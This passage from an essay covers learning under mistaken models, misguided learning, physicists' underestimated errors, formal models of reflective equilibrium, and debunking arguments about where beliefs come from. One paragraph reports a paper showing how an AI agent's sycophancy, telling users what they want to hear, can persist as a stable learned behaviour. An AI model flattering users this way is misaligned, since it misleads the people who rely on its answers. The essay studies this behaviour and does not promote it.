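If B's payoff is fixed, a single trial would reveal the mistake. Suppose the agent expects 0.4 from B on average but assigns a probability of 0.05 to a payoff of 0.7. It expects to lose 0.1 by trying B now and to gain 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in each later round, so the trial is worthwhile if more than ten rounds follow. An agent that is certain about B, or cares only about the next payoff, will never try it. A little doubt and a long horizon are therefore often enough to escape this error, but they are less reliable when the agent's hypotheses leave out the truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*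 (2026) describes a 2017 result that a patient agent's beliefs may then never settle, although a short-sighted agent's do.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo combined misspecified models with strategic choice in 2016. According to *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), agents in their *Berk–Nash equilibrium* consider only wrong accounts of how actions lead to outcomes, and use data to find the one that fits best. They act on that account, and their actions generate the data that make it fit best. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) extends the idea to agents who make an endless series of decisions.

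A predictive check could reveal the error in a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not in a self-confirming one. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a self-confirming belief must fit everything the agent observes, whereas a Berk–Nash belief only has to fit at least as well as the alternatives. An agent in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may therefore already have data that contradict its model, while the agent that always chooses A has none.

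*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to an AI agent that can answer honestly or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). With a correct model of its rewards, the agent would settle on one behaviour unless both were rewarded equally often. With the mistaken model in the paper, both behaviours can be stable if each is rewarded more than half the time, so sycophancy can persist even where honesty would be rewarded more often.

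### Learning that makes beliefs worse

Evidence can also lead people away from an initially correct belief. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overrate themselves while trying to learn about an outside condition that also affects their results.

Suppose a teacher has a skill of 40 points but believes it is 46. The class has an ability of 50, and the teacher's first estimate of it is correct. The average test score is the teacher's skill plus the class's ability, minus half the gap between the difficulty of the lessons and the class's ability. Each term the teacher sets the difficulty equal to their estimate of the class's ability. When the score is lower than they expected, they never question their own skill, so they work out what class ability would explain the latest score.

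| Term | Difficulty of lessons | Expected score | Actual score | Ability the teacher infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 87.6 | 85.8 | 40.4 |
| Eventually | 38.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 38.0 |

The lessons become too easy, which lowers the scores and makes the teacher even more pessimistic about the class. The gap between expected and actual scores shrinks every term, from 6 points to nothing, while the teacher's view of the class becomes less accurate. By the end, the teacher underrates the class by 12 points, twice the size of their original mistake about their own skill.

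A teacher who underrated their own skill by 6 points would do much better. They would overrate the class at first, but the harder lessons would then lower the scores and partly correct this mistake, so they would end up overrating the class by only 4 points. According to *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, underconfident people's mistaken learning limits itself in this way and therefore does little harm.

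Two experiments support the theory. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), overconfident subjects put in less effort and formed worse beliefs about a marker's accuracy as they learned about it, while the experimenters found no effect in underconfident subjects. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased people experiment to gather new information was sometimes counterproductive. These results suggest that being able to test beliefs doesn't always lead people to correct them, at least when they interpret the tests with an inflated view of their own ability.

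The scores from the first term do give the teacher evidence of the mistake. If the class's ability were 38 and the teacher's skill 46, lessons of difficulty 50 would have produced a score of 78, but the actual score was 90. A teacher who tried to explain the scores from all the terms together would find that these values don't fit.

### Evidence that people throw away

Critics of models in which people hold mistaken theories often object that people should notice when they keep seeing things they thought unlikely. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, reply that people ignore information that seems irrelevant, and that a mistaken theory affects what seems irrelevant. Their examples include people who don't realise how impatient they will be later, and sellers with false beliefs about what customers want.

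A rain forecaster who believes that days are independent can estimate the chance of rain from the number of wet days alone, and so has no reason to record their order. But if wet and dry days alternate, only their order provides evidence against that belief. When a critic later suggests checking the days after rain, the forecaster may not have the records to do so.

Some mistaken theories do require their holders to collect the evidence against them. The forecaster who considered only 0.4 and 0.7 had to count wet days to choose between them, and 500 wet days in a thousand is strong evidence against both. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues study which errors people will discover by accident in this way and which will last. An inquirer who wants to find unexpected errors should therefore keep some records that their theory gives them no reason to keep. This is only a partial remedy, because nobody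 can record everything.

### How well physicists knew their own errors

Physicists have good instruments, repeat one another's measurements and publish estimates of their own error, so their record shows how well experts can judge their own mistakes. Henrion and Fischhoff's chapter *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002), based on their 1986 study, gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later, it turned out to be wrong by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with that value would have produced the same error.

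To see how common such surprises were, they treated each older measurement as a forecast of the later, more accurate value. If the stated errors were right, only 2 percent of the later values would fall more than 2.3 standard deviations from the older ones. The share was 7 percent for 306 estimates of particle properties. For seven other quantities, with 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

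*Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) gives part of the explanation. A laboratory often based its stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series measures only scatter, as does the spread of the ten scales' readings.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. He compared the difference between every two measurements of the same quantity with their combined uncertainty. Among seven fundamental constants, 22 percent of pairs differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty, when about 5 percent should have. Nearly 8 percent differed by more than five times that uncertainty, which should happen in less than one in a million pairs.

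Because Bailey's method needs no true value, it can be applied widely but cannot detect a bias that the measurements share. Bailey found that physics measurements agreed better when they were published close together in time, and inferred that shared expectations or methods had influenced them. Without that influence, the disagreements would probably have been larger, so 22 percent may understate the problem.

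Measurements of the speed of light show how a shared bias can build up. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces the ones below, given in kilometres per second. The last column divides each measurement's distance from today's value of 299,792.458 by its stated error.

| Source | Value | Stated error | Distance from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
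| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Raymond Birge, who recommended the 1942 value, was impressed that different methods had converged on it. In 1957, he observed that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. He attributed this to how investigators correct errors. A new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first, so the investigator looks for sources of error and corrects them until the result is close to that value, and "Then he stops!" Each correction may be sound, but the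 decision about when to stop looking introduces a bias because it makes each new result depend on the earlier ones.

The physicists could have noticed at the time that the four measurements from 1935 to 1941 agreed unusually well. If the measurements had been independent and their stated errors correct, they would have agreed this closely only about 1 percent of the time. But the close agreement could also have meant that the physicists had overestimated their random errors, and it didn't show whether the accepted value was too high or too low.

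The correction to the accepted speed of light began with engineers who were using radar to measure distances. During the Second World War, a British radar system called Oboe located aircraft from the time a signal took to return, and the accepted speed gave systematically wrong positions. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he compared distances from an American radar system with ground surveys. He checked his equipment and calculations for other faults, and only as a last resort used the known distances to calculate the speed of light. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service independently analysed the discrepancies, which grew with distance, as they would if the assumed speed were wrong. Her analysis implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s.

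Isaac concludes that precision helps inquirers escape a false consensus. This is partly right, since a gap of 17 km/s is harder to overlook when the stated error is 2 km/s than when it is 14. But precision had also made the wrong value persuasive, because the 1935 result rested on almost 3,000 observations. The ground surveys supplied distances that nobody had adjusted to fit the accepted speed of light, which more observations of the same kind could not have done.

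Isaac also recommends blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. They then can't stop looking for errors just because they like the answer. Blinding protects against the habit Birge described, but not against using a faulty value like Millikan's in the calculation.

### Predictions in moral inquiry

Moral views can fail factual tests when they rest partly on claims about the world. Aristotle's defence of slavery depended on claims about what some people were capable of, which imply predictions about how those people would live if they were free and educated. But a society that accepts the claims may never see those predictions tested. Several American states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, which suppressed evidence that they could learn. Like the agent that never tried option B, people who acted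 on the belief had fewer chances to find out that it was false.

A moral principle by itself can at most predict what people will judge. Someone who accepts totalism might expect to approve of its verdict on any new case, then find that they can't accept its verdict in favour of a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living. This failed prediction shows that the principle conflicts with a judgement, but not which of the two is wrong. If the same upbringing produced both the principle and the judgement, they may well agree, but that wouldn't show that either is right, just as correctly predicting a faulty scale's next reading doesn't show that the scale is accurate.

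People can also predict where their own reflection will lead. Someone could write down a credence of 0.9 that they will still hold a view after hearing the best objections to it, and by doing this for many views, they could find out whether they are well calibrated. This would help them decide when to stop reflecting, but it measures how stable their views are rather than whether they are correct, so they could score very well even with a bias that survives every objection.

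People tend to search for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, and to stop once the conclusion is acceptable. Birge's explanation therefore suggests a further precaution, which is to decide how much weight an argument's premises deserve before working out what follows from them. This would make it harder to steer the argument towards a familiar answer, but people would still rely on their initial judgements of the premises, and would have nothing like Aslakson's ground surveys to compare those judgements with.

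## Does moral reflection correct bad starting judgements or preserve them?

Moral philosophers have no independent measurements to check their judgements against, so they compare the judgements with one another and with general principles. They usually aim for reflective equilibrium, a state in which their judgements and principles fit together. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If a rule of inference permits a conclusion that people refuse to draw, they can amend the rule or, if they are unwilling to do that, accept the conclusion. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

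### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls would begin with *considered judgements*, which a person holds with confidence and makes when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. These conditions remove many careless mistakes, but they concern the circumstances in which someone judges, so a considered judgement can still be badly wrong. Requiring confidence can even make matters worse. The encyclopedia describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels a hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. If this person discards hesitant judgements at the start, they lose the ones most likely to correct the rest.

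In a *narrow* equilibrium, the person looks for principles that match their initial judgements and changes only a few judgements that don't fit. Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels preferred a *wide* equilibrium, in which the person ideally considers every principle they might plausibly accept and every argument for it, along with relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Any judgement may change. Michael DePaul, another defender of the method, allows for something like a conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of what they believed.

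Wide reflective equilibrium tests moral judgements against background theories, but this helps only if the theories don't depend on the judgements they are supposed to test. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and for that reason alone adopts the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. They also hold that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices. Together, the two theories imply the original conviction, but they add no support for it because one of them was adopted only because of that conviction. Daniels therefore required background theories to have some independent support.

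His requirement rules out theories that a person derives from the judgement in question, but not theories that share a cause with it, such as the person's upbringing.

### The objection from bad inputs

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given any reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief matches its credibility. Without one, he thought, beliefs in reflective equilibrium could be a coherent fiction. Peter Singer had argued in 1974 that the method is too conservative, so that people who start with different views will keep them. He later added that some of our considered judgements are emotional reactions left over from evolution.

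Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the objection a more precise form in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine a person whose considered judgements include the belief that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions don't exclude this, since the person may be calm, well informed, disinterested and confident. The person then follows the method perfectly, adjusting their principles and other judgements to fit, and still holds the belief at the end. Kelly and McGrath think the belief is plainly unreasonable, so following the method perfectly is not enough to make a view reasonable.

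They object to the claim that going through the process justifies the result. They don't fault the method for failing to correct this person's views, and they remark that no good method need do so for someone who starts from there. That is fair, since nobody blames the rules of laboratory practice when a committed creationist follows them and remains a creationist. They propose that people should start only from judgements they are already justified in holding. But then something other than coherence has to determine which judgements those are before the reflection begins.

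Most defenders of the method reject this restriction. Excluding some judgements in advance requires standards, and those standards may conflict with what a person would accept after considering all the arguments. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon prefers to consider every judgement on equal terms. He also denies that carrying out the method conscientiously always justifies accepting the result. When two people reach different equilibria, he thinks they should find where they diverged and ask whether either made a poor decision there.

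Defenders add that the objection applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. Someone in wide equilibrium can consider Singer's argument about evolution and then discard the judgements it discredits. This is a good reply only for people who find such arguments convincing because, as the encyclopedia points out, a principle or theory affects the result only if the person accepts it, which depends on their other judgements. The random killer could consider every argument ever made against killing and find none persuasive.

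### Reflection as a formula

For decades, philosophers argued about whether the method is too conservative without saying exactly how it works. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can carry out. The model contains a list of sentences on some topic and a fixed record of which sentences imply which others. A person accepts some of the sentences, rejects some and leaves the rest open. These are their commitments, *C*, and they begin with an initial set, *C*₀. They also have a theory, *T*, made up of one or more principles from the same list. The value of their position is

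*Z* = α<sub>A</sub>·*A* + α<sub>S</sub>·*S* + α<sub>F</sub>·*F*,

where the three weights add up to 1 and each of the other terms is at most 1.

*A*, for *account*, measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting their negations separately. *d* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view.

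*S* stands for *systematicity*, which is higher for theories that derive many consequences from few principles. A theory with *p* principles and *k* consequences, including the principles themselves, has *S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*k*)².

*F* stands for *faithfulness* to the initial commitments. If the person has dropped or reversed *c* of them, *F* = 1 − (*c*/*N*)². Adding new commitments does not change *F*.

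The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest *Z* for their present commitments, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* for that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that *Z* never falls and that the process always ends. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other position has a higher *Z* and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

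None of the three terms refers to truth. The computer calculates *Z* from the initial commitments, the record of implications and the weights, so it would return the same number whether the commitments were true or false.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example based on a 2008 article by Judith Thomson. It has four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed on a false charge, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
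2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies 1 and 3 but contradicts 2. Someone who starts by accepting 1, 2 and 3 therefore has consistent judgements that sentence 4 almost explains. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the formulas give these values.

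| Position | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt 4 as the theory, leave the judgements alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Then accept 4 and reverse the judgement on 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Keep all three judgements, each as a separate principle, and reject 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

The process goes through the first position and ends at the second, which is a full equilibrium. The person now thinks that the bystander must let the trolley kill five people, which is also what Thomson concluded. The loss of faithfulness from reversing the judgement lowered *Z* by only 0.006. Keeping all three judgements would have lowered it by 0.088, because the person would have needed three principles instead of one.

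The calculation uses only the pattern of implications, so we can replace the four sentences with any others that have the same pattern. The person then keeps the judgements in the first column, gives up the one in the second, and ends with the same score of 0.994.

| Judgements that the principle implies | Judgement that it contradicts | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to enslave citizens. It is wrong to enslave allies. | It is acceptable to enslave foreigners. | It is wrong to enslave anyone. |
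| The emperor may torture prisoners for fun. He may burn villages for fun. | It is wrong of him to starve a child for fun. | The emperor may do whatever amuses him. |

In the first row, reflection removes a prejudice, and in the second it removes the only decent judgement the person had. In both cases, it tends to remove whichever judgement doesn't fit a simple theory. This helps when a person's errors are exceptions to a sound principle, but does harm when their sound judgements are exceptions to a bad one.

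Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Faithfulness must have more than four times the weight of systematicity for keeping all three initial judgements to score higher than reversing the second. With such weights, the person in the second row would keep the judgement about the child, but the person in the first row would also keep the prejudice against foreigners. Beisbart and colleagues say how conservative the method is depends on the weights. They leave open whether the weights should be the same for everyone, vary with the topic, or be chosen by the person reflecting.

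### What the simulations found

Freivogel used this model to test whether reflection leads people to agree. He generated 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven sentences with no content, and two random sets of initial commitments for each pattern, which gave 26,000 starting positions. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77 percent of those led to exactly one, and the rest led to several because the computer breaks ties at random. The same initial commitments can therefore lead a person to different equilibria without any mistake in reasoning.

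In 2,444 of the pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of these, or about 27 percent, both positions led to the same one. Freivogel calls this respectable for random starting positions, and also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Only 7 percent of the pairs of initial commitments could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31 percent of the pairs of final commitments. But 17 percent of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible.

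To test the charge that anything can be justified in this way, he also took 30 patterns of implication and started from every possible position in each. A person can accept, reject or leave open each of the seven sentences, which allows 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 positions, excluding having no view at all, and 65,580 across the 30 patterns. In a typical pattern, 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore eliminates most combinations of views. But in all 30 patterns, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. If one of the seven sentences had been that killing at random is required, some starting position would have led to a full equilibrium that includes it.

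Freivogel replies that people who find they have reached such different equilibria should take this as a reason to reconsider. That is sensible advice, but the people in his simulation cannot follow it because they never learn of one another. It also would not help a group whose members all started with the same mistaken judgements.

He attributes the increase in agreement mainly to systematicity, and his results with other weights fit this explanation.

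| Weights on *A*, *S* and *F* | Pairs that reach the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start and end | Typical number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% and 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% and 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% and 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% and 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% and 23% | 55 |

The more weight people give to systematicity, the fewer positions they can end up holding. But everyone in these simulations gives it the same weight, so part of their agreement comes from this shared standard. The standard brings them closer to the moral truth if that truth is simple, but biases them all in the same way if it is complicated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *On the limits of idealized values* why simplicity should count in ethics at all. Simple theories in physics have often turned out to be true,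 but we have no comparable record for ethics.

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests the charge of conservatism by comparing the same model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One keeps the initial commitments and finds a small set of principles that implies them. The other keeps the commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. Across 11,250 simulations with two sets of weights, the model moved further from its starting points and removed more inconsistencies than these procedures when the weights favoured account and systematicity, but did worse with the other set. The results support Freivogel's conclusion that the method need not be too conservative, but they measure how far people move, not whether they move in the right direction. A process that takes people further from any starting point will also take them further from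 good starting judgements.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which people encounter cases one at a time. A case is a row of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far a case may differ from it. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, the person can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the central example, or change the limit.

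Suppose two people accept any case that differs from a central example, YYYN, in at most one answer. Both also feel they should accept NYYY, which differs in two. One changes the central example to NYYN and the other changes it to YYYY. Either change covers the new case, but the first person will now reject YYNY and the second will accept it, even though they began with the same principle and intuition and neither broke any rule.

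Communities of ten such people who started with different principles ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Those who started with the same principle diverged less, but their divergence grew with the number of intuitions they had, because each conflict with an intuition required another choice. They came close to a single equilibrium only when they also shared a strategy for resolving conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they met the cases. Giving them intuitions that all pointed to one necessary feature made a difference only when they had few intuitions.

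These results count against the idea that careful reflection by itself leads people to one answer. They also count against the simplest form of the bad-inputs objection, because people's final views depended on choices along the way as well as on their starting judgements. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who talked to one another would agree much sooner, and they mention teachers who tell students which analysis of a thought experiment is most widely accepted. That would produce agreement, but students who simply adopted the accepted analysis would not be providing independent evidence for it.

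### Stopping too early

In both models, reflection ends when the person has no further reason to change anything. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that this stopping rule favours certain errors. Once a morality has become consistent, it is the only standard for judging whether it is finished. If the process has gone wrong, the result will still be stable and so will satisfy the rule.

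Armstrong's second point is that random slips during a long reflection, which might come from faulty reasoning or ordinary human weakness, don't necessarily cancel out. Reflection continues after a slip that creates a conflict between values, but ends after one that happens to make them consistent. His example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom, a difficult balance that becomes much easier if they drop one of the two values. They then no longer face a conflict that would lead them to reconsider the dropped value, so it is unlikely to return.

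The long-run risk of losing a value depends heavily on whether later reflection can restore it. Suppose each round of reflection has a 1 percent chance of dropping a certain value by mistake. If the value never returns, the chance that it has gone is 63 percent after 100 rounds and over 99 percent after 500. If each round also had a 10 percent chance of restoring a missing value, it would be missing only about 9 percent of the time in the long run. When lost values can't return, more reflection makes the loss more likely, which is worrying for a proposal to reflect for thousands of years.

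Armstrong's argument is not backed by data and applies best to a single mind. In a society, people who still hold a value can remind those who have dropped it, and books preserve the reasons for it. Opponents of slavery could appeal to principles of equality that slaveholders already professed in other contexts. This protection disappears if everyone drops the value, or if those who keep it have no influence on the rest.

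One of his remedies is to stop the process from moving too far from where it began. The faithfulness term in the formal model does this by continually comparing the person's views with their initial ones. But it protects every initial judgement equally, including the prejudice against foreigners. Anyone who chooses its weight has to decide whether to worry more about losing good starting judgements or keeping bad ones, and that depends on how good they think those judgements are.

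A reader of the post proposed another safeguard, that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had suggested something similar elsewhere. This rule would catch the person who drops freedom or culture. But another reader observed that replacing separate moral rules for different races with one rule for everyone also makes a morality simpler, so a loss of complexity can accompany a good change as well as a bad one.

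### What would make the endpoint mistaken?

So far, "bad" judgements have been ones most readers will recognise as bad. People disagree about what makes them mistaken, and the answer affects which errors can survive reflection.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, reflection can satisfy every standard of coherence and still reach the wrong conclusion, just as the ten scales can agree on the wrong weight. All the errors described above can survive: a false judgement that the person's principles support, a true one they gave up for simplicity, and a value they lost by accident.

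Constructivists hold that truths about what a person should do depend on that person's own evaluative outlook. In Sharon Street's version, a judgement that someone has a reason to do something is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all their other judgements about reasons. Her critics ask about an imaginary, ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun, has his facts right, reasons perfectly and finds no conflict among his values. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people and would not be making a mistake, though other people would still have reasons of their own to stop him.

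In a 2009 paper, Street defended the same view of another coherent eccentric, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street observed that if he starts to mind the agony when Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Such details show how unlike us a fully coherent eccentric would be. That gives us some reason to distrust our first reaction that he must be confused, although it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong.

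Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, disagrees with Street. She argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to certain moral principles. If she is right, Caligula has overlooked a contradiction that he could find by reflecting carefully enough on his own judgements. The random killer would also be incoherent, and internal criticism could in principle correct even monstrous starting judgements. This would be the most hopeful answer to the bad-inputs objection, but Street and many others reject Korsgaard's argument.

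On Street's view, fewer coherent outcomes count as mistaken, but some still do. A coherent person can be wrong about the facts, and so about what their values require of them. Someone who supports slavery, but would oppose it if they knew what enslaved people were capable of, is mistaken by their own standards. Armstrong's lost value is harder to classify, because the person has lost something important by their original standards but nothing by their current ones. A constructivist has to say which standards determine whether this is a mistake.

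Carlsmith examines a closely related view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, which has been something like his own best guess. It holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after some ideal process of reflection. People can still be wrong about what is valuable for them, because their present values may differ from those they would reach. For example, a man may devote himself to the happiness of what he thinks is a puppy, but would stop if he knew it was a robot without feelings.

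It is hard to say which process of reflection is ideal. Knowing all the facts would save the man from wasting his affection on a robot, but it would not tell someone how to weigh a principle against an intuition. The order in which people learn the facts may also affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to the altruist. To the altruist now, this looks like brainwashing, but after reading the novel they would think it had opened their eyes. Knowing exactly what the novel would do does not settle which view is right.

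One way to choose a process of moral reflection is to use the one the person prefers. But people may have conflicting preferences about how to reflect, and some would choose badly. For example, someone might favour a process that fixes their beliefs early and leaves them permanently ignorant or deceived. Saying that they would reject this process if they had reflected more presupposes a better process by which to judge it.

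Another answer is to accept any process that people would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith replies that "self-ratification is too cheap", since a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could also be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks only postpones the problem. If ten copies of a person think about a question for a thousand years, one can still ask why there were not a hundred copies, or who checked their conclusions.

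He does not think this makes reflection useless. Different processes of reflection might lead to similar values, and even if they don't, very few of his possible future selves would want to fill the universe with helium. He may reasonably trust most of those selves more than his present self. But he does not think any single endpoint has the authority that a realist gives to the moral truth, and he concludes that people must partly decide which of their possible selves to listen to.

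If he is right, neither the altruist who refuses to read the novel nor the one who reads it is failing to discover their true values. Either could still be wrong about how the novel would affect them, or about what they would do as an egoist, and evidence can correct those errors.

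## Can people find their own biases by examining how they reason?

Comparing judgements with one another can leave a bad one in place. People can also ask how they came to hold a judgement. If it came from upbringing, natural selection or wishful thinking, that looks like a sign of bias, and they can find that sign without knowing the correct answer.

### Where a belief came from

Some explanations of a belief also support it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of thinking a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen. Other explanations give no support, as in the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone, such as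 "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on the facts. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

Almost every belief has some cause that has no bearing on its truth, so having such a cause cannot always be a reason to give up a belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses a thought experiment to separate the worrying cases from the harmless ones. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to tell you that they hid messages in half of the videos to push viewers towards one reading of the data. They will not say which video you saw, but everyone who saw the hidden messages believed what they suggested.

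The experimenter says that you now have about a 50 percent chance of having been in the primed group. The chance may be higher. Suppose the messages favoured pet therapy, and all 50 primed participants found the data convincing, as did 25 of the 50 unprimed ones. A convinced participant then has a two-thirds chance of having seen the messages. You cannot dismiss this by replying that pet therapy does work and you were lucky to read the data correctly. Anyone, including the experimenter, might be under some hidden influence, but she has no particular evidence that she is.

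Vavova uses the case to distinguish two principles that are easy to confuse.

- The No Independent Reason Principle requires people to lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have no good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken.
- The Good Independent Reason Principle requires this only to the extent that they have a good independent reason to think they *are* mistaken.

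An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it. The first principle leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using their senses. White thinks it underlies the worry about origins, and distrusts it for that reason. Vavova accepts only the second principle, which is enough to deal with the pet therapy case.

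It also gives Cohen a reason to worry. Setting aside his view of the distinction, he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well. If the question has a correct answer, one group is wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. He would have had one if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students adopted his opinions uncritically, while Oxford's was dull.

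Vavova then imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on this one distinction. To judge independently whether he was wrong about it, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, which would leave him nothing to judge with. Her principle therefore does not require him to revise anything. She counts this as an advantage, since it separates ordinary doubts from sceptical ones. But it also means the principle gives no warning of errors in a person's most basic assumptions, which would affect the most other beliefs.

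Learning where a belief came from can matter even when it doesn't require giving the belief up. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that when a theist learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing, this information alone can make her belief somewhat less justified. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, considers "gray cases", in which learning about an origin is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. He thinks it can still give the person a practical reason to respond to the worry. That seems right for Cohen, who could go back over the arguments with someone from Harvard.

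### Natural selection and moral beliefs

In 2006, Sharon Street used an argument from origins against moral realism. She argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that it favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce. Darwin had speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street argued that if moral truths do not depend on what anyone values, selection would have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence.

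Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, replies that an influence can produce true beliefs even if it doesn't favour them for being true. Selection favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs and tigers because people with inaccurate ones were more likely to die. To show that selection misled us about morality, Street needs the further premise that the true moral beliefs differ from the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce.

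Most people accept that premise, but because of their moral beliefs. They think, for instance, that racial discrimination is wrong, although suspicion of people who looked different may once have been useful. This leads to a dilemma. If we may rely on some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad, we can use them to correct others. If we may not rely on any, we have no grounds for saying that the true beliefs and the useful ones differ. She compares this second case to being asked how likely two sealed boxes are to contain the same kind of thing, which we cannot judge if we know nothing about the contents.

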